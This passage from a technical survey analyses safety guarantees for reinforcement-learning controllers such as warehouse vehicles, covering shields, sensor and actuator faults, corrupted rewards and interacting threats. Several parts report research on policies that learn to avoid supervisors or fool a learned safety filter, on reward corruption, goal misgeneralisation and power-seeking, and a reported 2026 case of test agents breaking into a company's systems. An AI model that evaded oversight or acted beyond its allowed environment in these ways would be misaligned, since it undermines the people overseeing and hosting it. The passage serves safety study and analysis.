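2. Turn the counts into a confidence interval for each transition probability, narrow enough to be useful and wide enough that all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals with, say, 95% confidence.
3. For every state, calculate an upper bound on the failure probability under the safest policy and the worst transitions in the intervals.
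4. Give the controller a violation budget equal to the permitted failure probability. At each step it chooses an action together with a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if no next state receives less than its bound from step 3, and if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no higher than the current budget.

Suppose the current budget is 0.10 and an action leads either to the packing area, with probability at most 0.6, or to the open floor. Budgets of 0.04 for the open floor and 0.14 for the packing area are acceptable because their worst-case average is $0.4 \times 0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.14 = 0.10$. The shield would reject budgets of 0.05 and 0.15 because their worst-case average is 0.11.

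Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit on the true MDP, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. A safety case can then include a claim such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs fail", where 95% is the confidence that the sampled data gave intervals containing the true probabilities, and 1% is the limit on the vehicle's failure rate.

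The proof requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety and a shield that receives the correct state of that model. It also requires an assumption about transitions that never appeared in the samples, since no amount of data can prove a transition impossible. The experiments assume that either the set of possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition is known. Without such an assumption, consider a model with 1,000 possible transitions and 20,000 samples for each state and action. At 95% overall confidence, a collision that never appeared in the samples could still have a probability of up to about 0.0005 per step, which allows a failure probability of about 10% over 200 steps.

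Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game. With too few samples, the method sometimes could not produce a shield, but when it did, the shielded runs met the required safety level. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short of that level with small and moderate samples, although it frequently earned high rewards. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a small failure probability, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The intervals also cover only the sampling error in the environment where the samples were collected, so a shield learned on a dry floor has no guarantee on a wet one unless someone widens the intervals or collects new samples.

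Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common kind of shield with a probability threshold does not guarantee a limit on the failure probability of a whole run. It blocks an action that raises the risk too much compared with the safest alternative, but the risks of successive steps add up. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores risks already taken, and they acknowledge that the vehicle may reach states in which no action is safe enough. They also compare two ways of using a learned interval. If an action leads to an accident with a probability between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The optimistic shield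 helps a learner gather data, but only the robust one could support a safety claim.

Heck and colleagues also prove that any shield that guarantees probabilistic safety must interfere with at least one safe policy. In a warehouse version of their example, the probability of a collision may be at most 50%. In each run, the vehicle enters aisle 1 or aisle 2 with equal probability, then chooses between a safe action and one that always causes a collision. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the aisles is just within the limit. A shield that allows both such policies must also allow a policy that takes the dangerous action in both aisles and always fails, because the shield observes only one aisle per run and cannot distinguish this policy from the safe ones. The violation budgets avoid this problem because the controller has to declare in advance how it divides the risk between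 the aisles.

### Observations within a limited error

When the sensors change, the warehouse behaves as before but the policy acts on the wrong information. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this with a state-adversarial MDP. Each true state $s$ has a set $B(s)$ of states that the sensors might report instead, for example all positions within 10 cm. An adversary $\nu$ selects a report $\nu(s)$ from this set, the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, and the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

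In their analysis, the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, and the rule for making it does not change over time. This assumption covers a fixed bias and many attacks on a network with fixed weights. A lagging or frozen camera again fits only if the state includes enough history.

Small errors in the reported state can ruin a good policy. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state MDP in which an adversary swaps the state reports so that the optimal policy always picks the wrong action and receives no reward. A policy that acts at random still receives some reward because it ignores the reports. They also show that some MDPs with this kind of adversary have no policy that is best from every starting state.

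For a frozen policy the outlook is better, since nobody has to find an optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation gives the policy's worst-case return, with the worst report chosen afresh at each state. The corresponding calculation for the failure probability takes

$$g_k(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, g_{k-1}(s')$$

outside $U$, with the same boundary conditions as $f_k$. Averaging $g_H$ over the starting distribution gives an upper bound on the failure probability for any sensor errors that stay inside $B$. The developer still needs evidence that they do stay inside, and the calculation requires a list of states and a model of the transitions.

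Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that needs neither. It depends on how much the policy's distribution over actions varies between states that the sensors might confuse. Call the largest such difference

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s}\;\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

where TV is the total-variation distance. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the sensor errors lower the discounted return by at most

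$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\, \varepsilon .$$

The bound explains why it helps to train a policy to respond similarly to similar inputs, which the training method does by penalising large differences. But it is a loose guarantee. For a typical discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. Two returns can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1%.

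The argument with two vehicles gives a simpler result for failure probabilities. The vehicles issue the same command with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, and the same command has the same consequences when issued from the same state. Sensor errors within $B$ therefore add at most $H\varepsilon$ to the failure probability.

Measuring the change in the policy's actions is essential here, because multiplying $H$ by the change in the observation mechanism $O(o \mid s)$ gives a useless bound when a sensor is biased but has no random noise. Suppose a rangefinder that used to report the exact distance to an obstacle now always reports 2 cm too much. At a true distance of 300 cm, the old reading is always 300 cm and the new one is always 302 cm. These two distributions share no outcome, so their total-variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the bound on the extra failure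 probability is $H$. A bias of 2 mm or 2 m would give the same bound, because the total-variation distance here doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are or whether the difference affects the policy's actions.

Now suppose the policy drives on when the reading is at least 150 cm and brakes otherwise. The bias changes its command only when the true distance is between 148 and 150 cm. $\varepsilon$ is still 1 because the commands differ completely inside this band, but the two vehicles can behave differently only in runs where a reading is taken inside it. At 2 m/s, with ten readings a second, the vehicle covers 20 cm between readings, so about one approach in ten has a reading inside the 2 cm band. If one nominal run in 100 includes an approach at this speed, the bias adds at most about 0.001 to the failure probability. This bound is cautious because it counts every late braking as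 a collision.

### Shields under imperfect perception

A shield that receives the wrong state may allow an unsafe action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for an aircraft moving along a taxiway, which uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

Their shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of estimates. The method uses a separate collection of labelled images to calculate how large the set must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. If the set includes "slightly left of centre" and "far left", the aircraft may steer left only if that is safe from both positions.

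The strongest theorem in the study covers perfect perception only. Let the shield allow an action when, after it, the safest continuation leads to failure with a probability of at most $\lambda$ within a fixed number of steps. If the aircraft starts safely and always has at least one permitted action, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n .$$

This differs from the guarantee of a shield that compares each action with the safest alternative, because the same absolute threshold applies everywhere. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting in the experiments, the bound on the failure probability reaches 96% after 30 steps. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.001 over 200 steps, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.000005.

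Scarbro and colleagues leave guarantees under imperfect perception to future work, both for one step and for a whole run. One obstacle is that the labelled images have to come from the same distribution as the images in use, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera records. They suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on and repeating the calibration, but don't prove that this would solve the problem. Even if each set had a 99.5% chance of containing the true state, the chance of at least one miss in 30 steps could be as high as 15%.

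They calculated failure probabilities in a model instead of giving a proof. They used a small wheeled robot in a simulator as a stand-in for the aircraft and collected 5,500 images. The model had 15 positions on the taxiway and three actions: left, right and straight ahead. They counted how often the network produced each set of estimates at each true position, put these frequencies into an MDP, and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps.

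The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures than a shield that used a single estimate. Larger sets reduced failures further, but they more often left the aircraft with no permitted action. The conformal shield completed more runs than the baseline with 95% sets but fewer with 99% and 99.5% sets, mostly because the aircraft got stuck. A safety case that uses such a shield therefore needs a separate argument about what a stuck aircraft does, because stopping on an active taxiway is not obviously safe. The model also draws a new perception error at every step, whereas a smear on the lens causes the same error repeatedly, so the calculated failure probability might not apply to it.

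### Commands that are not carried out

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two models for unreliable execution. In the probabilistic version, the motors carry out the policy's command with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise an adversary chooses the action. This resembles an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the executed action is always a mixture

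$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

of the command $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$, which resembles a constant force or an unexpectedly heavy robot.

The probabilistic version is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular set, so a worst-case Bellman equation applies. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this model is also closely related to sets defined by total-variation distance. The command is unchanged with probability $1-\alpha$, so when the execution step is included in the transitions, the distribution over next states moves by at most $\alpha$ in that distance. Over $H$ steps, the failure probability therefore rises by at most $H\alpha$. If one command in 1,000 goes wrong and a run has 200 steps, the increase is at most 0.2. The Bellman calculation will usually give a smaller figure,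 since most wrong commands do not lead to a collision.

The noisy version fits a permanently weak brake well, whereas the probabilistic version hardly fits, because every braking command goes wrong and $\alpha$ would have to be 1. Suppose commands run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full drive, and the motors and brakes deliver half of each command. Setting $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\bar a = -a$ gives $u = 0.75a - 0.25a = 0.5a$, so a guarantee for $\alpha = 0.25$ covers this fault. It also covers much stranger faults, such as a vehicle that accelerates at a quarter of full power when the command is to coast, and this generality raises the calculated failure probability.

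Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. In the noisy version, the best policy may have to randomise. They also prove that an exact algorithm for the probabilistic version converges to the best worst-case return, but the proof doesn't cover the neural networks they train on the same principle. A safety case for such a network has to evaluate the frozen policy that training produced. This is an easier problem, because finding the most damaging adversary for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which only the adversary makes choices.

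### Overridden actions during training

Sometimes developers themselves change how actions are executed. A supervisor may stop the vehicle, a limiter may cap its speed, or a shield may replace its action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what a policy learns when this happens during training. In its modified-action MDP, the executed action comes from a rule $\mathcal P_A(u \mid \pi, s)$, which may depend on the state and the whole policy. This rule is more general than the execution step $X(u \mid a)$, which depends only on the command. For example, it can represent a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activity before letting the vehicle proceed.

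Training algorithms differ in how they respond to the same override. Suppose the short route to the dock takes 20 seconds, but in half of the runs a supervisor on that route holds the vehicle for another 30 seconds. The short route then takes 35 seconds on average. A detour without a supervisor always takes 30 seconds.

An algorithm that compares whole policies by their total reward, as evolution strategies do, will select the policy that takes the detour because it scores higher, even if the algorithm has no information about the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt show that such algorithms find the best policy for the environment with the overrides included, so they can produce policies that avoid supervision.

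Q-learning leads to the short route. This algorithm estimates a value $Q(s,u)$ for each executed action in each state and moves it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ the next state. The formula contains the best next action, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. Being held up teaches the algorithm the value of waiting, but doesn't lower its estimate for driving on. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the optimal policy for the MDP without any overrides.

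Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of an actual next action instead of the maximum, so its solution depends on which next action the program uses. If it is the one the policy would have chosen, the solution again ignores the overrides. If it is the one the vehicle executed, the estimates include future interruptions, and the policy learns to stay away from places where they happen, but not to choose its current command to avoid an override. An algorithm that compares total rewards can learn both. For example, if a limiter stops the vehicle whenever the command exceeds 1.5 m/s, such an algorithm may settle on 1.49 m/s. That is harmless, but Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a program learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned safety filter.

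Ignoring overrides can be a drawback. If the "override" comes from a motor that was damaged when the vehicle drove over a kerb, a policy trained by Q-learning has no reason to avoid the kerb. The result also holds only if the training log contains the executed actions. If it contains the commanded actions instead, the overrides become part of the transitions of an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning takes them into account.

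A frozen policy no longer adapts to its supervisor, but it keeps the behavior it learned in training. A safety case that relies on a supervisor or limiter should therefore record whether that component was active in training, which algorithm the developers used, and which actions they logged. The theorems describe what the algorithms converge to, but a real training run may stop well before convergence, so the developers also have to test the frozen policy with the override both on and off.

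### Rewards that are wrong or that change later

The reward signal a learner receives in training can differ from what the developers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) models this problem as a corrupted-reward MDP, which has a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a household robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be an error, but the robot cannot conclude that baking cakes is better, because the reward for cakes may be the corrupted one.

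The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards states that without some assumption about the corruption, no learner does well in all cases. The proof pairs each environment with a twin. Let the true reward $r(s)$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the true reward in the twin be $1-r(s)$, with a corruption that makes the observed rewards the same in both. The learner receives the same information in both, so it behaves the same way. If it earns $G$ over $T$ steps in the first environment, it earns $T-G$ in the twin. Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest returns possible in the first environment. The learner falls short of the best return by $G_{\max}-G$ in the first and by $G-G_{\min}$ in the twin. These shortfalls add up to $G_{\max}-G_{\min}$, so at least one of them is half of this or more. The worst possible learner falls short by $G_{\max}-G_{\min}$, so every learner's worst-case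 shortfall is at least half that of the worst learner.

Everitt and colleagues take this as a reason to specify how the observed reward relates to the true one, and fairly modest assumptions are enough:

- If the observed reward is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true one, a policy that is optimal for the observed reward loses at most $2\varepsilon T$ of true reward over $T$ steps.
- If $2q+1$ separate sources report each reward and at most $q$ of them can be wrong, the majority is always right.
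- If at most 3 of 100 well-paid drop-off points have faulty scanners, a vehicle that picks one of the 100 at random ends up at a faulty one at most 3% of the time. A vehicle that always goes to the point with the highest reading might choose a faulty one every time.

Each assumption needs its own evidence in the safety case. For the majority rule, this means showing that one software update cannot corrupt most of the sources at once.

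All of this concerns training. Once the policy is frozen, the probability of a complete run, including every reading, command and executed action, is

$$\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} O(o_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\,X(u_t \mid a_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,u_t).$$

The reward does not appear in this formula, so changing $R$ after deployment does not affect the vehicle's behaviour or, for the same unsafe set $U$, its failure probability. The exception is a policy that takes the reward as an input, perhaps to adapt through its memory. The reward signal is then part of the observation, and the developer has to treat an error in it as a sensor fault.

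The failure probability can rise because the definition of failure has changed, even if the vehicle behaves as before. Suppose the owner closes an aisle to vehicles for a stocktake. The vehicle will drive through it as often as before, but if driving there is now dangerous, the aisle belongs in $U$. As long as the stocktake changes nothing else, the developers can measure the increase without new runs by counting the runs in the old test logs that entered the aisle.

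## Theory of threats that interact or cannot be separated

Each guarantee for a single component assumes that the rest of the loop behaves as modeled. In a real warehouse, the lens may be dirty while the brakes are worn. A safety case built from separate guarantees therefore needs a result that covers simultaneous changes. Such a result exists for the case where the amount each mechanism can change in a single step is limited.

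### When separate limits add up

*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) contains the general result, a theorem about chains of models. If one model differs from a second by at most $\delta_a$ per step, and the second from a third by at most $\delta_b$, then the first differs from the third by at most $\delta_a + \delta_b$. Extending this to sensors, motors and floors is an inference from the theorem, but a short one. Treat the frozen policy as part of each model and replace one mechanism at a time:

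1. $M_0$ is the nominal loop.
2. $M_1$ has a changed observation mechanism, which differs from $O$ by at most $\delta_O$ in total-variation distance at every true state.
3. $M_2$ also has a changed execution step, which differs from $X$ by at most $\delta_X$ for every command.
4. $M_3$ also has changed transitions, which differ from $P$ by at most $\delta_P$ for every state and executed action.

Each replacement changes one component, so the argument with two copies of the vehicle applies to it. Over $H$ steps, it raises the failure probability by at most $H$ times its own limit. Adding the three increases gives

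$$p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M_3) \le p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M_0) + H(\delta_O + \delta_X + \delta_P).$$

A changed starting distribution adds a distance of $\delta_0$ once per run. Over 200 steps, with per-step limits of 0.00001, 0.000005 and 0.00001, the three mechanisms together add at most 0.005.

The limits must hold at every state, including states that the vehicle reaches only because of another threat. Suppose a puddle lies in a bay that the vehicle never enters in normal operation. Testing the puddle alone would show no extra failures. A camera fault sends the vehicle through the bay in 3% of runs, which is harmless while the bay is dry. With both the fault and the puddle, up to 3% of runs can end with the vehicle sliding into somebody.

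The tighter bound, which counts a change only where nominal runs meet it, therefore does not add. For the puddle it is zero. A developer can still use it, but has to count the puddle along the runs of a vehicle that already has the camera fault. Write $F$ for the failure probability with a given set of threats present. Then

$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{neither}) = \big[F(\text{first}) - F(\text{neither})\big] + \big[F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first})\big].$$

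This is exact, but the last bracket requires evidence about the second threat with the first one present.

Total-variation distance handles slight, constant changes badly. The 2016 theorem helps with these by also allowing two models' outputs, such as positions, to differ by up to $\varepsilon$. These allowances add up along the chain too, and the developer enlarges the unsafe set by the total $\varepsilon$ before calculating the failure probability. The method works best when the system corrects its own deviations. For example, if a new floor shifts the vehicle by 1 cm per step and the loop removes a tenth of any gap per step, two vehicles that start together, one on each floor, never drift more than 10 cm apart.

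In one of the paper's case studies, a simplified model of an office building's heating left out the outdoor temperature and the random noise. Its output was allowed to differ from the full model's by up to 0.16 degrees, with a probability of at most 0.073 per step of exceeding that. In a simulation of 200 steps, the difference exceeded 0.16 degrees four times, against a calculated limit of about 15. The per-step limit was correct and fairly cautious, but the bound it gives on the chance of at least one excess in 200 steps is practically 100%.

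Errors in the reward and the transitions also have an additive bound, though it concerns the return. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the simulation lemma. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\epsilon_R$ limit the error in the reward, and let $\epsilon_T$ limit the summed absolute error in the transition probabilities, which is twice the total-variation distance. The returns of one policy in the two MDPs then differ by at most

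$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this sum overstates the damage and replace it with

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

They also construct a pair of MDPs with exactly this difference, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_R = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the older bound is 109, although no return can exceed 100. The new bound is 10 for the reward error alone, 49.7 for the transition error alone and 54.8 for both. The combined bound is less than the sum because the worst case already counts all reward as lost once the two MDPs diverge, so an error in that reward adds nothing.

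A sum can also conceal a dependence between components. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) has a bound for deterministic transitions in which a reward error $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and a transition error $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ change the return by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + w\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}, \qquad w = \frac{\gamma\, m L_r}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\, m L_f)}, \qquad m = 1 + L_\pi .$$

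Here $w$ is the weight on the transition error, and the constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how steeply the reward, the policy and the transitions respond to their inputs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, the weight is about 42. If a misconfigured sensor doubles every reading, the policy can respond twice as steeply to the true state, so $L_\pi$ becomes 1. The weight then rises to 180, so the same transition error counts more than four times as much.

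The bound holds only if $\gamma\, m L_f < 1$, and a vehicle will rarely meet that condition. Two vehicles 10 cm apart that receive the same command usually stay 10 cm apart, which makes $L_f$ at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition then holds only if the policy's output barely changes with its inputs.

### Two harmless faults and a collision

Two faults can cause a collision together when neither would alone, as in the earlier example of the lagging camera and the weak brakes. The effect is easy to calculate if the camera has a dusty lens instead of a lag. A loaded vehicle travels at 2 m/s, detects obstacles 4 m away and slows by 1 m/s². Its braking distance is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the deceleration, so it stops after 2 m. Dust cuts the detection range to 2.5 m, which is still enough. Worn brakes cut the deceleration to 0.6 m/s² and increase the braking distance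 to 3.33 m, which is still within the 4 m range of a clean lens. With both faults, the vehicle needs 3.33 m to stop but detects the obstacle only 2.5 m away, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s.

The size of the interaction is

$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first}) - F(\text{second}) + F(\text{neither}).$$

In the example, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, the largest value possible when neither threat ever makes the vehicle safer. The additive bound still holds, but it is useless here because the dust turns a certain detection into a certain miss between 2.5 m and 4 m, which makes $\delta_O$ equal to 1. The bound adds limits on the mechanisms, whereas a developer who tests each fault separately adds the measured increases in failure probability, both of which are zero here.

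Medical statisticians use the same formula. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses it to define the interaction of two treatments on an additive scale, and also defines interaction on a multiplicative scale, which compares ratios of risks. An interaction can be present on one scale and absent on the other. If the failure probability is 0.001 without faults, 0.01 with either fault alone and 0.1 with both, each fault multiplies the risk by ten, so there is no multiplicative interaction, but the additive interaction is $0.1 - 0.01 - 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.081$. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, a paper on epidemiology, calls the additive quantity the interaction contrast and cites several researchers who find it the more meaningful of the two.

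For a safety case there is a further reason to prefer the additive scale. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of runs in which each threat is present, and $q_{12}$ the share with both. If nothing else links the threats to the risk, the failure probability over all runs is

$$F(\text{neither}) + q_1\big[F(\text{first}) - F(\text{neither})\big] + q_2\big[F(\text{second}) - F(\text{neither})\big] + q_{12}\, I.$$

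The interaction matters in proportion to how often the threats coincide. Suppose each fault is present in 1% of runs, and every run includes an obstacle at the edge of the detection range. If the faults are independent, both are present, and the controller fails, in one run in 10,000. If a neglected maintenance schedule causes both faults, and half the runs with one also have the other, the controller fails in one run in 200. Tests of each fault alone would find no failures in either case, so the developer needs evidence about common causes as well as about each fault.

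Interactions can also be negative. Suppose a camera fault causes failures only at junctions, in 2% of runs, and a brake fault causes them only on ramps, in 3%. If these failures are independent, both faults together cause failure in $1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 = 4.94\%$ of runs, slightly less than 5%. Adding the separate increases does not underestimate the risk here because each fault causes failure through a different mechanism, whereas in the braking example both faults use up the same safety margin.

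Testing every pair of faults can also miss a failure that occurs only when three are combined. Suppose dust cuts the detection range from 4 m to 3.5 m, wear cuts the deceleration to 0.7 m/s², and a slow processor delays braking by 0.4 seconds. The vehicle needs 2.86 m to stop with worn brakes, 2.8 m with the delay and 3.66 m with both. Each fault alone and each pair leaves enough room, but with all three the vehicle needs 3.66 m and has only 3.5 m.

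In these examples, making any fault worse never helps the controller, so a developer can test only the case where all the faults are at their worst permitted severity. If the controller succeeds there, it will also succeed under every milder combination. However, the developer needs evidence that worse faults never help. For instance, if a very dusty lens triggers a slow mode, a moderately dusty one may be more dangerous.

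### One physical change, several labels

Actuator noise can count as a change to the execution step $X$ or, if an analyst includes that step in the combined transitions $\bar P$, as a change to the transitions. Suppose a robot's motor fails to respond to 10% of commands to move forward one cell, or it always responds but the wheels spin on the spot in 10% of attempts. In both cases, $\bar P$ gives a 90% chance of moving. Any policy therefore has the same failure probability under either fault, and an analyst can't use a log of commands and positions to tell which fault occurred.

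The label still affects the argument. An engineer who enters the fault under both $X$ and $P$ counts it twice, which only loosens the bound. If two engineers each assume the other has entered it, they leave it out. The chance of moving falls to 81% if both causes are really present.

Folding can also change the reward, because the reward may depend on the executed action, for example through a penalty on energy use. When Tessler and colleagues rewrite their model of unreliable execution as a robust MDP, the uncertainty set therefore contains changed rewards as well as changed transitions. A single faulty motor must then be marked in both the reward and transition columns.

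Folding also assumes that execution depends only on the command. The rule that Langlois and Everitt use for modified actions can depend on the whole policy, so folding it into the transitions gives a different $\bar P$ for every policy. This works while the policy is frozen, but the developers have to derive $\bar P$ again after retraining, even if nothing else has changed.

A wet floor can also count as a change to either the transitions or the starting conditions. If the state omits friction, the wet floor changes $P$. If the state includes friction, $P$ already describes how the vehicle moves at each level of it, and the wet floor changes $\mu_0$. This choice determines which bound applies. Suppose the wet floor lasts all year and changes the transitions by at most 0.00005 per step. With friction outside the state, the failure probability over 200 steps rises by at most $200 \times 0.00005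 = 0.01$. With friction inside the state, every run starts in a state that never occurred in training, so $\delta_0 = 1$ and the bound is useless.

Describing a rare but violent change through $\mu_0$ gives the smaller bound. If the floor is an ice rink in 2% of runs, this adds at most 0.02, whereas 200 times a large $\delta_P$ exceeds 1. However, including friction in the state requires the nominal $P$ to describe icy floors correctly, even though training never visited one.

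An analyst can take this much further by adding the dirt on the lens, the wear of the brakes and the grip of the floor to the state, and letting $O$, $X$ and $P$ be fixed rules that depend on these quantities. Every fault that persists through a run is then a change to $\mu_0$, and the table of components shrinks to one column even though nothing in the warehouse has changed.

A team can adopt a fixed convention by writing down what the state contains and what "action" means, and having everyone follow it. Wibowo and colleagues do something like this when they assign lighting that stays constant during a run to the initial state and moving lighting to the transitions. Such a convention solves at least the clerical problem, because it prevents double entries and omissions and gives each sub-claim a definite meaning.

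But a convention can't make two threats independent. The dusty lens and the worn brakes together cause a collision with the obstacle under any convention, since the interaction formula needs only a way to switch each threat on and off. Some redesigns also change how a convention assigns hazards. If engineers add a friction sensor and put its reading into the state, hazards move from one column to another, and the older sub-claims have to move with them. Two changes in the same column may also need separate evidence. A lamp that is too bright all day and a moved shelf both belong to $\mu_0$ under the convention of Wibowo and colleagues, but testing one provides little evidence about the other.

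### Changes that conceal each other

Wibowo and colleagues describe a vehicle-like agent that is either on the left or on the right. At first, 70% of its runs begin on the left, and the camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of runs begin there, and the camera swaps left and right. The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, so the distribution of observations stays the same even though the initial state distribution $\mu_0$ and the observation function $O$ have both changed.

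The changes do show up when somebody records the true state next to the observation. The pair of true left and reported "left" had probability 0.7 and now has probability 0. Wibowo and colleagues argue that this always happens: changes in several components cannot cancel in the joint distribution of state, observation, action, next state and reward. The argument is sound and has a short proof. The joint distribution determines each factor, for instance through

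$$p(o \mid s) = \frac{p(s,o)}{p(s)}$$

wherever $p(s) > 0$. If two joint distributions are equal, all their factors are equal in every situation that occurs.

However, this result applies only to factors, and changes to physical parts can still cancel each other. Suppose an electrician crosses the motor's wires, so that "forward" turns it backward, and a new gearbox reverses the motion again. The vehicle responds to each command exactly as before. No factor has changed if $a$ is the command, but two have changed if $a$ is the motor's actual rotation. An analyst who records only commands would conclude that nothing had happened, and would not expect the vehicle to move the wrong way if a standard gearbox were later installed.

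The joint distribution also describes only a single step, so it can miss changes in how errors persist. For example, a position sensor may be off by 10 cm to the left or right, with equal probability. It could either draw a new error at every reading or keep the same error for the whole run. Readings taken once per run at surveyed points would show the same distribution of errors in both cases. However, a policy that averages its last ten readings would remove most of the varying error but none of the constant error. Adding the current error to the state fixes the model, but the modeler has to anticipate that errors may persist.

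The controller is in a worse position than the analyst because it never receives the true state. Wibowo and colleagues point out that the mirrored camera may become detectable once the agent moves, since its movements appear mirrored as well. A third change, swapping the left and right motors, can remove this clue. A command to go right then moves the vehicle left, and the mirrored image shows it going right. If the room is symmetrical apart from people whom the camera cannot see, the record of observations and commands has exactly the same distribution as before, for as long as the vehicle runs.

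If people work only on the right, the vehicle now starts on their side in 70% of runs, up from 30%. No monitor that reads only observations and commands can raise a justified alarm. Locating a change from data therefore requires outside information, such as an independent position measurement, and experiments must determine how well practical methods do this.

### Threats that no single component contains

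Some threats do not fit any column until the analyst rebuilds the model. For example, brakes may lose a little force with every hard stop. The execution step $X(u \mid a)$ gives the same force for the same command, but the force from these brakes also depends on how many hard stops came before. Adding the wear to the state restores the Markov assumption. If a run lasts one trip, the thousandth run then starts with more wear than the first, so the initial state distribution $\mu_0$ shifts by an amount that depends on how the policy brakes.

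Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use the same method for a policy that keeps learning after deployment. They store its changing parameters in the state, so the rule for choosing actions stays fixed. They accept that this dramatically increases the number of states. Even tracking 100 levels of wear for each of four brakes would multiply the number of states by 100 million.

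Other people and machines adapt to the controller as well. Suppose the risk when a worker steps in front of the vehicle is 0.001 each time, and a new policy halves it to 0.0005. The workers notice how reliably the vehicle stops, and they start stepping out three times per run instead of once. The risk per run rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0015. The policy has caused $P$ to change, so a test with the workers' old habits makes the policy look safer than it is. An analyst could include what the workers have learned in the state, but would then need a model of how they learn.

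Missing states and actions cause a different difficulty. If a drone can land in the aisle but $S$ has no state for this, some real transitions lead outside the nominal MDP, so the distance between the real and nominal transitions can't be calculated state by state. One remedy is to add a single state called "anything else", count it as unsafe, and set an upper limit on the probability of entering it at each step. This is valid, but the limit has to come from experience outside the model.

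Missing actions are harder to notice because a learned controller may find effects that its designers never listed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. One interpretation is that the designers had assumed the wrong boundary for the environment.

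A policy may also have learned the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In training, every yellow line leads to the dock, and the vehicle learns to follow yellow lines. A new building with yellow lines around a crane changes $\mu_0$, and this change would be harmless if the policy had learned to find the dock. The danger comes from the building and the policy together, but the column for $\mu_0$ describes only the building. Gunter and colleagues state that their own model does not avoid goal misgeneralisation. The bounds for a frozen policy remain valid, because they hold whatever the policy learned, but they become useless as soon as the new building differs in every run.

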